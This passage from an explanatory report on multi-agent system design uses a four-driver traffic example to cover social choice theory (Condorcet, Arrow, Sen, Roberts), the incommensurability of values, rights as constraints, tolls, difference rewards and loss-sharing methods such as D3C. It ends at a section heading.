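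JUSTICE also leaves out much of what makes climate negotiations hard. All 12 programs receive the same global reward, so no region puts its own interests first. Because the method uses weighted sums, it can miss balanced policies, as in the robot taxi example. The paper describes the drastic early cuts in its policies as infeasible in practice. It also leaves tests with actual decision-makers to later work, so there is no evidence yet that negotiators would choose better from 22 policies than from one.

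Choosing from a menu like this is hard. With two objectives, the person choosing can look at a curve and see where a little more warming brings a lot more output. With the six or so objectives of the San Francisco study, no single chart shows all the trade-offs, and most policies are better than most others at something. Someone has to shorten the list, which also takes judgement. As their climate policy, Biswas and colleagues chose one that was slightly warmer than the coolest of the 22 because it brought a large economic gain. That choice is sensible, but it already trades one objective against the other.

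The way options are presented can also affect the choice. Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments showed that people are more likely to choose an option when the others make it look like the middle one. A negotiator who sees three highlighted policies, one of them called the compromise, may well lean towards that one, and an official looking at the four-driver table could be drawn to the mixed assignment because it is the middle row.

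Choosing an outcome directly still implies weights, which the official can work out afterwards. The table below converts the weights from each procedure into a carbon price, valuing time at $20 an hour.

| How the official decides | Minutes per kilogram | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Government prices from before 2025 | 0.57 | 190 |
| Swing weighting, with 100, 80 and 20 points | 6 | 2,000 |
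| Equal weights, scaled over five rows | 7.5 | 2,500 |
| Equal weights, scaled over 15 assignments | 10 | 3,333 |
| Picking the mixed assignment | 2.5 to 12.5 | 833 to 4,167 |

The last row assumes that the official gives inequality no weight.

An official who picks the mixed assignment is therefore asking drivers to give up at least $833 worth of time for each tonne saved. The official may want that trade, but should compare it with what the city pays to cut carbon elsewhere. If new boilers in schools would save a tonne for $190, the city could choose the even split, spend the same $833 on boilers and save more than four tonnes. The comparison also matters because the official can't choose again every morning. The traffic software needs a weight or a limit that still makes sense when the number of cars changes, and a single choice from the table is consistent with a wide range of weights.

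## Deciding whose values count when people disagree

Kwon and colleagues chose the objectives for their experiments in advance, but they also ask where global objectives do or should come from. For real systems, they suggest that users could state their goals in ordinary language, or that a program could learn the objective from people's feedback. But users disagree, and neither method shows how to combine their conflicting answers.

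Suppose three residents advise the city on the four-driver network. A commuter ranks the even split first, the mixed assignment second and everyone on the shortcut last. A climate advocate has the reverse ranking. An egalitarian ties the two equal outcomes for first and puts the mixed assignment last. If they vote on each pair of outcomes, the mixed assignment loses to both of the others by two votes to one. The even split ties with everyone on the shortcut, because the egalitarian abstains.

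That is at least a consistent ranking. But suppose the egalitarian breaks ties in favour of less carbon, and a more moderate environmentalist replaces the climate advocate. The environmentalist ranks the mixed assignment first, putting everyone on the shortcut second and the even split last. Now the even split beats the mixed assignment, the mixed assignment beats putting everyone on the shortcut, and putting everyone on the shortcut beats the even split, each by two to one. Whatever the city chooses, two of the three residents would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

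### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people and a set of at least three outcomes. Each person ranks all the outcomes, perhaps with ties, and a rule turns every list of personal rankings into a social one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

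- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of personal rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the social ranking puts $x$ above $y$.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$.
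- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five.

One proof starts from groups that always get their way when their members agree. By weak Pareto, everyone together is such a group. The proof then shows that any such group with more than one member contains a smaller one. Repeating this step leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

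The three rankings in the cycle show how a group that always gets its way when it agrees shrinks to one person. Suppose the commuter and the moderate environmentalist form such a group. Both prefer the mixed assignment to everyone on the shortcut, so society does too. If society also ranks the even split above everyone on the shortcut, the commuter prevails against both others. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to rank the mixed assignment above the even split, and the moderate prevails against both others. A further step, which uses independence and weak Pareto, shows that someone who prevails alone on one pair prevails on every pair.

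Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose we use the Borda count, where a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice none. With the rankings in the cycle, every outcome gets 3 points. If the commuter now moves the outcome where everyone takes the shortcut from third place to second, it gets 4 points and beats the even split, which still has 3, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

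Every practical method gives up one of the conditions or uses more information than rankings.

| How the city decides | How it avoids Arrow's result |
|---|---|
| One official sets the weights | The official is a dictator in Arrow's sense |
| Majority vote on each pair of outcomes | The result can be a cycle |
| Points for each rank | The ranking of two outcomes can depend on a third |
| Median vote on one weight | It assumes that people's preferences fit a simple pattern |
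| Adding up people's welfare | It compares one person's gains with another's losses |

Learning an objective from feedback usually belongs in the third row. The standard method pools many people's choices between pairs of options and fits one reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when people differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, this method amounts to a Borda count. If tied options share their points, the original three residents' rankings would give the mixed assignment 2 points and each of the others 3.5.

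### Sen and comparisons between people

Rankings leave out how much each person cares. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that utilitarian economists had compared one person's gains with another's losses, but in the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Without these comparisons, welfare economics had roughly the information on a ballot paper, which is what Arrow's theorem assumes.

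Suppose the city had the missing information and could score each resident's welfare on one common scale. The commuter scores 60 under the even split, 50 under the mixed assignment and 0 with everyone on the shortcut. In the same order, the climate advocate scores 0, 40 and 60, and the egalitarian 50, 45 and 50. The mixed assignment has the highest total, at 135 against 110 for each of the others, although it loses a majority vote against either one. If the egalitarian minds inequality much more and scores 0 under the mixed assignment, its total drops to 90 and it comes last. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so any rule based on rankings alone would give the same result in both.

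Adding scores meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores instead of rankings. Other rules also become possible, such as maximin, which requires knowing who is worst off but not how large anyone's gains are. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award credits him with showing how assumptions about comparing people affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists. It adds that one can't say anything worthwhile about inequality without such comparisons.

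Someone still has to supply the scores, and residents who report their own have a reason to exaggerate. The inequality measures earlier in the report avoided this problem by comparing commutes in minutes, which the city can observe without relying on what residents report. But this requires deciding that a minute counts the same for everyone, and a nurse who is late for a shift might disagree.

### Voting on a weight

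The city could instead ask the three residents how many minutes of driving a kilogram of carbon is worth. The commuter says 0, the climate advocate 20 and the egalitarian 5. Adding the median, 5 minutes per kilogram, to total driving time gives 330 for the mixed assignment, 340 for the even split and 360 for everyone on the shortcut. The mixed assignment wins because it has the lowest total, even though it lost both of its majority votes among the same three people.

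The weight ballot gave the egalitarian no way to express their main concern, inequality. If the egalitarian cared only about time and carbon, at 5 minutes per kilogram, they would rank the mixed assignment first. It would then also win both majority votes, because the climate advocate would side with the egalitarian against the even split, and the commuter would side with the egalitarian against putting everyone on the shortcut. The two ballots give different results only because the egalitarian also cares about inequality.

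Duncan Black's 1948 work explains why the ballots would otherwise agree. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the outcomes can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then wins every majority vote. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox can't be single-peaked. Anyone who judges the four-driver outcomes by time plus weighted carbon has single-peaked preferences, because each further kilogram of carbon saved adds at least as many minutes as the one before. The egalitarian's preferences don't fit that order, and no other order works for everyone, because whichever of the three outcomes is in the middle is somebody's last choice.

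Voting on outcomes lets residents consider everything they care about, including values the designer forgot. They may also find it easier to judge a 75-minute commute than a rate in minutes per kilogram. But the result covers only the outcomes on the ballot, while a weight still applies when the number of cars changes.

Exaggerated answers also affect the median less than the mean. The mean of the three answers is 8.3 minutes per kilogram, which would still select the mixed assignment. But if the city used the mean, the climate advocate could raise it to 21.7 by claiming 60 instead of 20, which would put everyone on the shortcut. The same claim would leave the median at 5.

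Adding a second question, on the weight for inequality, may not solve the egalitarian's problem. If the other two residents answer 0 and the egalitarian answers 3, the median is 0 and the mixed assignment still wins. Yet two of the three residents prefer each equal outcome to the mixed assignment, which the commuter and the advocate dislike for opposite reasons. So a city that takes the median on each question separately can choose an outcome that majorities reject.

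The weight ballot is therefore the better choice for a rule that must run every day, but only if the voters accept the formula behind it. The city could check this by showing them the outcome the ballot selects and holding a vote between it and its main rivals. The mixed assignment would fail this test. The egalitarian's answer of 5 minutes would also break their tie in favour of the even split, which would then beat both rivals. The city would have good reason to revise its formula before relying on the median.

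### Systems that gather values from people

Three lines of research have built such procedures into software.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, had simulated drivers vote at a crossroads of two one-way roads. They trained one model to minimise the number of stops and another to minimise waiting time. Every five seconds, the controller polled the drivers approaching the junction on which aim to pursue for everyone, then decided whether to change the lights.

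Suppose six of ten cars vote for fewer stops and four vote for less waiting. The stops model scores keeping the current green light at 0.55 and switching at 0.45, while the waiting model scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. Under majority voting, only the stops model counts, so the light stays green. Under proportional voting, switching scores 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.63 and keeping scores 0.37, so the light changes. The smaller group prevails because, at that moment, the waiting model favors switching much more strongly than the stops model favors keeping the light.

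Korecki and colleagues simulated 100 hours of traffic at each of six levels, from 17 cars to 64. On its own, the stops model learned never to change the lights, which left the cars on one road waiting forever. The waiting model on its own kept waits close to zero by switching the lights constantly, but this caused many stops. Both voting schemes balanced stops against waits. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four traffic levels and equally well at one. At the busiest level, it produced fewer stops but longer waits.

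Voting wasn't always better than a fixed formula. In light traffic, a controller trained on the product of stops and waits beat the proportional scheme on both measures. In the two heaviest traffic settings, the proportional scheme roughly matched the better of the sum and product formulas on each measure.

No simulated driver's preferences changed, although the paper describes its method as following values that change. Half of the drivers always preferred fewer stops and half preferred shorter waits, and only the mix of drivers at the junction varied. The scores also depend on the units of measurement. The method rescales each model's predictions so that larger numbers look like stronger preferences, so recording waits in tenths of a second would give more influence to the drivers who prefer shorter waits.

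In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each group of people with similar priorities, instead of merging everyone's preferences into one. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which one better serves each value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. From these answers, the program learns a shared measure of each value and groups people who give the values similar weights.

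They tested it on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents with five different sets of weights balanced professional conduct against saving lives by any means. The program sorted them into four or five groups, whose weights reproduced an average of 97 per cent of their members' choices, compared with 92 per cent for an earlier method. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights for reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The program sorted them into four to six groups and reproduced 91 per cent of their choices, compared with 89 per cent. It was worse at learning what comfort meant, and matched the agents' judgments on only 75 per cent of the pairs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had tested an earlier version on real data in 2025, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

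This method avoids Arrow's theorem by not producing a single ranking. It suits a product that can treat each group differently, such as a navigation app with several settings. But a city has one road network and has to choose one traffic pattern. The city could at least use the groups to see whether residents disagree about weights. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, but they often disagree about what equity means.

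In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) used votes from real people to design a rule for sharing money. Four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divided it among them. After playing under two different rules, the players voted for one. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people contributed and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win those votes.

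Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts 5 into a shared fund, while three others have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Equal division gives each player 4.4. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute gives the richer player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute gives the richer player 2.5 and the others 5.0 each. The trained rule was closest to the last of these, but paid very little to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. In votes by new human players, it beat all three simpler rules.

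Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because the players always chose between two rules. The experiment still shows a weakness of majority voting, because a rule could win every vote by pleasing the three poorer players, regardless of what the fourth wanted. In a 2025 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues trained a program to raise the players' total earnings instead of its share of the vote. They then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which players preferred.

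### Values without a common scale

All these votes on weights assume that some number of minutes is worth a kilogram of carbon. Some philosophers deny that such an exchange rate exists for some pairs of values. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

A small improvement can reveal this. Suppose a council can't say whether the even split or everyone on the shortcut is better. Engineers then cut total time on the shortcut from 320 minutes to 319. This is a clear improvement, so if the two outcomes had been equally good, everyone on the shortcut would now be better. If the council is still unable to choose, it never thought them equal. (John Broome and others give a different explanation, which is that "better" is vague and the council is dealing with a borderline case.)

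Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they are still comparable and calls them *on a par*. Her argument, applied to the roads, starts with a plan that emits 8 kilograms but takes 600 minutes, which is clearly worse than the even split. If we shorten this plan one minute at a time until it takes 320, it seems implausible that saving any single minute could make the two plans incomparable, so the 320-minute plan must still be comparable to the even split. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains we remove one by one.

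Many economists are unmoved by this debate, because the city has to choose something and every choice implies a rate, even if the city refuses to state it. Leaving the rate unstated can also lead to waste. For example, the city might accept 10 extra minutes of driving per kilogram saved on one road while passing up savings at 2 minutes per kilogram on another.

The reply is that a choice can imply a rate without justifying it. If the council tossed a coin between the even split and putting everyone on the shortcut, the even split would imply a rate of at most 2.5 minutes and the shortcut a rate of at least 12.5, but the toss would give no reason to believe either figure. The argument about waste is sound, but it shows only that the city should use the same rate on both roads. Any rate between 2 and 10 minutes would remove the waste.

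These positions lead to different designs. A designer who thinks there is a correct rate should estimate it and let the program maximise the sum. One who agrees with Raz should have the program remove options that are worse on every measure, show the rest to an accountable body and record the body's choice as a decision, without claiming that it was the only reasonable one. Chang holds that when options are on a par, people can give themselves a reason to favour one by committing to it. A designer who accepts this should have the program recognise such cases and pass them to people.

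A range of weights is a practical compromise. If the council agrees only that a kilogram is worth between 4 and 9 minutes, the mixed assignment has the lowest sum of time and weighted carbon throughout the range, so the council needn't settle on an exact figure. If the range is 1 to 6 minutes, the mixed assignment has a lower sum than the outcomes with three or four drivers on the shortcut throughout that range. The program can discard those two outcomes and let the council choose among the other three.

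### Rights as limits on the vote

Some claims shouldn't depend on anyone's choice of weights. Suppose all four drivers use the shortcut, each taking 80 minutes, and three of them propose to ban the fourth from it. Their commutes would fall to 70 minutes and the fourth driver's would rise to 85. The ban would pass by three votes to one and would also reduce total time. A right to equal treatment would forbid the permanent ban, but could allow the drivers to take turns staying off the shortcut.

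Giving such a right a large weight doesn't guarantee its protection, because small benefits to many people can add up to more. Suppose the objective adds a 500-minute penalty whenever traffic blocks the entrance to a fire station. If blocking it would save each of 4,000 drivers 8 seconds, the weighted sum favours blocking it, because the total saving is 533 minutes. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a similar result for an agent that uses fixed weights to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. As the task becomes more valuable, the agent becomes almost certain to choose it, even in situations where people never reward that choice.

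They also study an agent that learns from human rewards when to obey the rule. This agent does better, but later training that rewards only the task can undo what it has learned. Such training can't undo a hard prohibition, but a mistaken prohibition also stays in force. A hard prohibition therefore makes most sense when one violation would be disastrous and people can define the forbidden act with confidence. "Never block the fire station" meets both conditions more easily than "never treat residents unfairly".

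Giving a veto to everyone who would lose anything is far too broad, and the changes it allows would depend on where the city happened to start. If the city starts at the 80-minute equilibrium, all four drivers would accept the even split or the mixed assignment, because both shorten everyone's trip. If it starts at the even split, at least one driver would veto any change, however much carbon it saved.

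Sen proved in 1970 that even narrow rights can conflict with what everyone wants. His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a more adventurous man enjoy it. The adventurous man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, the prude won't read the book and the other man will. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead, so a rule that respects both men's rights sometimes violates the Pareto condition. Many people would accept that in this case, because both men's preferences are about someone else's private life.

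In a traffic system, the designer can first rule out options that violate a right, then use the agreed weights to rank the rest. Changing a right should require a separate procedure, such as legislation or a court ruling, because otherwise the majority could remove it in the same vote that sets the weights. If no option satisfies every right, the program should stop and hand the decision to people.

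### People who cannot vote

The controller at the crossroads polled only approaching cars, not pedestrians or the people who live beside the junction and breathe the exhaust. Carbon dioxide also affects people in other countries and people who aren't born yet, and none of them can take part in a city's vote.

Some governments appoint someone to speak for future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Courts can also set limits. In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law allowed so much to be emitted before 2030 that the cuts needed afterwards could severely restrict people's freedom. The successful claimants included young people, so the ruling didn't depend on giving rights to the unborn.

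A city could instead reserve seats for absent people in the vote on the carbon weight. The residents' answers were 0, 5 and 20 minutes per kilogram. If the city adds two representatives of future generations and both say 20, the median rises from 5 to 20 and everyone goes on the shortcut. If it adds two more commuters instead and both say 0, the median falls to 0 and the even split wins. The residents can't decide who gets a vote by voting, because they would first have to know who may take part in that vote.

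The instructions to the representatives matter as much as the number of seats. The representatives might reasonably base their answer on the estimated damage from carbon, most of which will fall on future people. At the US government's pre-2025 carbon prices, they would say 0.57 minutes per kilogram. The median of the five answers would then be 0.57, and the even split would win, although it emits the most carbon of any outcome in the table.

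## Making self-interested agents serve the objective

The even split won that last vote, but all four drivers would still take the shortcut because it saves each of them time. The city can give every agent the global objective, charge each one for the difference it makes, put a toll on the shortcut, have agents share their losses, or change the rules of the road. These options differ in what the city needs to know and in which agents they can bind.

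### Giving every agent the same objective

If the city owned all four cars, it could program each to minimise total time. The even split would then be the only equilibrium, since a car that moved to the shortcut would raise the total from 260 minutes to 265. The city could just as easily add carbon to the cars' objective. But this works only for agents that the city controls, which excludes commuters in their own cars.

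Giving every agent the group's total as its objective has drawbacks even when the agents are programs. Total time in the network ranges from 260 to 340 minutes depending on what all four cars do, so a program that is still learning can hardly detect the 5 minutes that its own switch adds. The total also doesn't reflect who does the unpleasant work. Gemp and colleagues trained five agents to maximise their total reward in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn rewards by eating apples, and the apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Three agents always ended up eating while the other two cleaned.

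### Charging each agent for the difference it makes

A *difference reward* compares the global objective with what it would have been without the agent. If $G$ is a cost, $z$ is the outcome and $z_{-i}$ is the outcome with agent $i$ removed, the agent tries to minimise

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea around 2000. In the even split, total time is 260 minutes. Without one of the drivers on S-B-E, the other three would need 65, 65 and 55 minutes, a total of 185, so that driver's score is 260 − 185 = 75. If the driver moves to the shortcut, total time rises to 265 and the score rises to 265 − 185 = 80. Both rise by the same amount because the driver can't change the 185. Subtracting the 185 also removes much of the variation that other drivers cause, which makes learning easier.

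Difference rewards work for any global objective, including one that counts carbon. With carbon weighted at 6 minutes per kilogram, they make the mixed assignment the only equilibrium. In other systems, they can leave agents in a poor outcome that improves only if two of them change together, because difference rewards rule out only outcomes that a single agent could improve. They also require working out what would have happened without each agent, which takes a good model of the roads.

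For people, the equivalent is a charge for the delay they cause others. The S-B-E driver's 75 minutes consist of a 65-minute commute and 10 minutes of delay to the other car on road B-E. On the shortcut, the commute would be 50 minutes and the delay to others 30, for a total of 80. A driver who had to pay for that delay would therefore stay on S-B-E. The economist Arthur Pigou argued for this kind of charge in 1920.

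### A toll on the shortcut

A city can rarely bill every driver for every delay, but it can charge a fixed toll on one road. Starting from the even split, the first two drivers to move to the shortcut each gain 15 minutes and the last two gain 5. So if all four value time equally, the result depends on how many minutes the toll is worth to them:

- Under 5 minutes, everyone still takes the shortcut.
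- Between 5 and 15 minutes, two drivers take it and the network settles into the mixed assignment.
- Over 15 minutes, nobody takes it and the even split returns.

A city that values a kilogram of carbon at 2.5 to 12.5 minutes wants the mixed assignment, so it should set a toll in the middle range. If it values carbon less, it should set a higher toll, and if it values carbon more, it should charge nothing. The toll falls as concern for carbon rises because the shortcut is the cleaner route in this example.

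A toll applies to everyone who uses the road, including visitors who don't know the city's objective. To set the toll, the city needs to know how heavy the traffic is and how drivers value time relative to money. Knowing how drivers value time matters a great deal when incomes differ.

Suppose the toll is $5, and two of the drivers value their time at $30 an hour and the other two at $15. The toll is then worth 10 minutes to the better-paid drivers and 20 minutes to the others. The better-paid drivers take the shortcut and reach work in 60 minutes, while the lower-paid drivers stay on the outer routes and take 75. (In another equilibrium, only one driver takes the shortcut, but it depends on an exact tie and ends if an indifferent driver changes route.) With a toll, the drivers who are better able to pay get the shorter trips in the mixed assignment.

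Everyone is still better off than without the toll, when all four drivers take 80 minutes. The better-paid drivers each save 20 minutes, worth $10, and pay $5. The lower-paid drivers each save 5 minutes, worth $1.25, and pay nothing. Who benefits most depends on how the city uses the $10 it collects.

| Policy | Gain to each better-paid driver | Gain to each lower-paid driver |
|---|---|---|
| $5 toll, city keeps the money | $5.00 | $1.25 |
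| $5 toll, refund shared by all four | $7.50 | $3.75 |
| $5 toll, refund to the lower-paid two | $5.00 | $6.25 |
| $5 toll, lower-paid drivers exempt | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Toll above $7.50 (even split) | $7.50 | $3.75 |

Refunding the money to the lower-paid drivers gives them the larger gain, but their commutes still take 75 minutes, so inequality in commute time remains 30 minutes. The refund doesn't change anyone's route as long as drivers receive it whichever route they take.

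If the lower-paid drivers are exempted from the toll instead, they take the shortcut, and the better-paid drivers find it too crowded to be worth $5. The lower-paid drivers get the 60-minute trips, but there is no revenue to share, and both groups do worse than with the refund, given how they value their time. A council that looks only at commutes might still prefer the exemption.

When all four drivers share the refund, each is as well off as in the even split, and the city emits 4 kilograms less carbon. Total driving time is 10 minutes higher, but the extra minutes fall on drivers whose time has a lower dollar value. Whether those minutes should count as a loss depends on whether time should be priced by income, a question that also arose with the weights.

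### Roberts' theorem

The city may not know what each driver's time is worth. It could ask, but drivers will exaggerate if they benefit from it. If the city wants to maximise the sum of everyone's valuations, suitable payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else, which makes reporting truthfully their best strategy whatever the others report.

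In 1979, Kevin Roberts showed how little else payments can achieve. His theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many outcomes, and the rule would choose at least three of them for some set of reports.
- Each person $i$ may place any value $v_i(x)$ on each outcome $x$, with no restriction on the pattern.
- Each person's utility is that value minus the payment.
- Telling the truth is a best choice for each person, whatever the others say.

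Any such rule must choose an outcome that maximises

$$c_x + \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x)$$

for some fixed constants $c_x$ and some weights $w_i$ that are never negative and not all zero. The payments may be as large as the designer likes and needn't balance.

This excludes maximin and the Nash product when the city applies them to reported values. An example with two plans, X and Y, shows why. Suppose another resident values X at $3 and Y at $5, and the city chooses the plan with the higher minimum value. If you value X at $10 and Y at $2, the minimums are 3 and 2, so the city chooses X. If you value them at $20 and $4, the minimums are 3 and 4, so it chooses Y. For honesty to pay in the first case, X can cost you at most $8 more than Y. For honesty to pay in the second, X must cost at least $16 more, or you would claim the first set of values. No price difference meets both conditions. (It can't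 depend on your own report, because you would then report whatever made your preferred plan cheapest.)

The constants $c_x$ matter here, but Kwon and colleagues leave them out when they cite the theorem as showing that only weighted sums of the local objectives can be optimised with certainty. Carbon and inequality measured in observed minutes both depend on the outcome and not on anyone's private valuation, so the city can put them into $c_x$. The theorem rules out objectives that combine people's reported valuations in some way other than a weighted sum, such as one that penalises inequality in reported welfare.

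It also doesn't apply when the city knows enough about the form of people's valuations. If each driver's only private information is a single value per minute, more rules become possible. And it doesn't cover programs whose objectives the designer can read and rewrite, which are the main subject of research on reward sharing.

### Sharing losses

In *reward sharing*, each agent passes on part of its own reward or loss to the others. Suppose each of the four drivers counts two thirds of their own commute time and a ninth of each other driver's as their loss. A driver who leaves the 80-minute equilibrium for an outer route adds 5 minutes to their own commute and saves the other three 10 minutes each. Switching adds two thirds of 5 minutes to the driver's loss and removes a ninth of 30 minutes. These amounts are equal, at about 3.3 minutes, so the driver exactly breaks even. With any more sharing,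 switching would reduce the driver's loss, so the 80-minute outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

| Toll on the shortcut, in minutes' worth | Share of own commute time passed on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Under 33% | All on the shortcut |
| 5 to 15 | 33% to 69% | Mixed assignment |
| Over 15 | 69% to 75% | Even split |

At 75 per cent sharing, every driver gives all four commutes equal weight. The even split needs almost that much sharing, while the mixed assignment needs much less. The city may want the mixed assignment for the sake of the climate, although no driver's loss includes carbon.

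Loss sharing can be applied to programs whose rewards the designer can change, or to people who have agreed to pay one another. It satisfies *budget balance*, meaning that it keeps the total loss unchanged, if the shares of each agent's loss add up to one.

### How D3C finds the shares

Gemp and colleagues designed D3C in 2022 to find the shares automatically, without a central authority. They start from the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which was proved for trade between one buyer and one seller. They read it as showing that no mechanism can be fully efficient, balance its budget, attract willing participants and make the intended behaviour an equilibrium all at once. D3C guarantees only budget balance and is designed to approximate the other three properties.

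The shares form a table of numbers called the sharing matrix, $A$. Row $i$ belongs to agent $i$ and shows how much of its loss it keeps and how much each other agent takes on. The entries are never negative and each row adds up to one. If $\ell_j$ is agent $j$'s original loss, agent $i$ now minimises

$$\ell_i^A = \sum_j A_{ji}\,\ell_j$$

Agents start out almost selfish, keeping 99 per cent of their own loss.

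Ideally, they would then adjust the matrix to minimise the price of anarchy. But calculating that requires the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome, which is impractical in any large system. Gemp and colleagues replace it with a local version that covers only the straight line between the agents' current behaviour and their next learning step. For positive losses that change smoothly, and for a small enough step $\Delta t$, they show that this local price of anarchy is, to a close approximation, at most

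$$\max_i\left\{1 + \Delta t\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log \ell_i^A + \frac{\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\ell_i^A\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\,\ell_i^A}\right)\right\}$$

The first term in the inner brackets is the rate at which the agent's mixed loss is growing. The second is large when the agent could reduce that loss quickly by changing its own behaviour $x_i$. The designer chooses the constant $\bar\mu$. The bound is low when agents' losses are falling and no agent has much to gain by changing its behaviour alone.

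Each agent works on its own part of the bound. In a simplified form that also allows negative losses, the update to its row is

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i - \eta\,\nabla_{A_i}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d\ell_i^A}{dt} + \epsilon\right) - \nu\log A_{ii}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ a small setting. The last term penalises an agent for giving away too much of its own loss, and the designer can switch it off by setting $\nu$ to zero. In effect, an agent keeps its current shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

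When agents learn by reinforcement and can't calculate these slopes, each agent changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the change for a number of training steps. If its loss rises, it adjusts its shares in the opposite direction.

In the four-driver network, ordinary selfish learners reached the 80-minute equilibrium, while drivers using D3C came close to the lowest possible total time. Drivers using D3C also had shorter commutes on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with Braess's paradox. In the five-agent version of Cleanup, agents took turns cleaning and eating, and each earned some reward.

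D3C has agents broadcast their rewards to one another. This is harmless when one company writes all the programs, but competing companies would have a reason to misreport their agents' rewards.

### Goals that the agents do not share

D3C minimises the agents' total loss. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues replaced that total with an arbitrary global objective and asked which goals sharing could reach. They began with a smooth version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player picks a number from 0 (defect) to 1:

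$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2 \qquad \ell_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1-1)^2$$

Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If both chose 1/2, they would lose only 1/2 each. The designer wants them to make some target pair of choices, such as 0.3 and 0.3.

Whether a target is reachable depends on budget balance. With sharing, player 1's best choice is

$$x_1 = \frac{A_{21}}{A_{11}+A_{21}}$$

and player 2's has the same form. For the target of 0.3 and 0.3, each player keeps 70 per cent of their own loss and passes on 30 per cent. But no balanced matrix can bring one player above 1/2 and the other below it. Player 1 goes above 1/2 only if $A_{21} > A_{11}$, and player 2 stays below 1/2 only if $A_{22} > A_{12}$. Adding the two inequalities gives $A_{21}+A_{22} > A_{11}+A_{12}$, and under budget balance both sides equal one. So half of the possible targets are out of reach. They include pairs as close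 together as 0.51 and 0.49, while a pair such as 0.05 and 0.45 is reachable.

If the designer drops budget balance, every target becomes reachable. For example, to get 0.8 from player 1 and 0.2 from player 2, player 1 can keep 10 per cent of their loss and pass 10 per cent to player 2, while player 2 keeps 40 per cent of theirs and passes 40 per cent to player 1. Neither player bears the rest of either loss. Economists call this money burning, and when the agents are people, someone has to bear the missing losses. When Kwon and colleagues ran D3C with a balanced budget, it came close to many of the unreachable targets, but did worse on those further from the reachable ones.

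In the zero-sum game tested, player 1 loses $x_1x_2$ and player 2 loses $-x_1x_2$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The equilibrium is at zero for both, but players who learn by small steps circle it without getting closer. No budget-balanced sharing matrix helps, even one that changes over time, because sharing's pull towards the equilibrium is proportional to the difference between the matrix's two row totals, which is zero when the budget is balanced. Without budget balance, a fixed matrix pulls the players inwards from some positions and pushes them outwards from others, so only a matrix that changes with their positions can keep pulling them in.

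Sharing also has no effect when all agents have the same objective, since any mixture of identical losses is the same loss. If every taxi in a fleet already minimises total driving time, sharing will not make the fleet minimise carbon. Dropping budget balance only rescales the losses and does not change the equilibria. The designer has to write a new objective, which is easy in a fleet with one owner.

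### The traffic and Cleanup experiments

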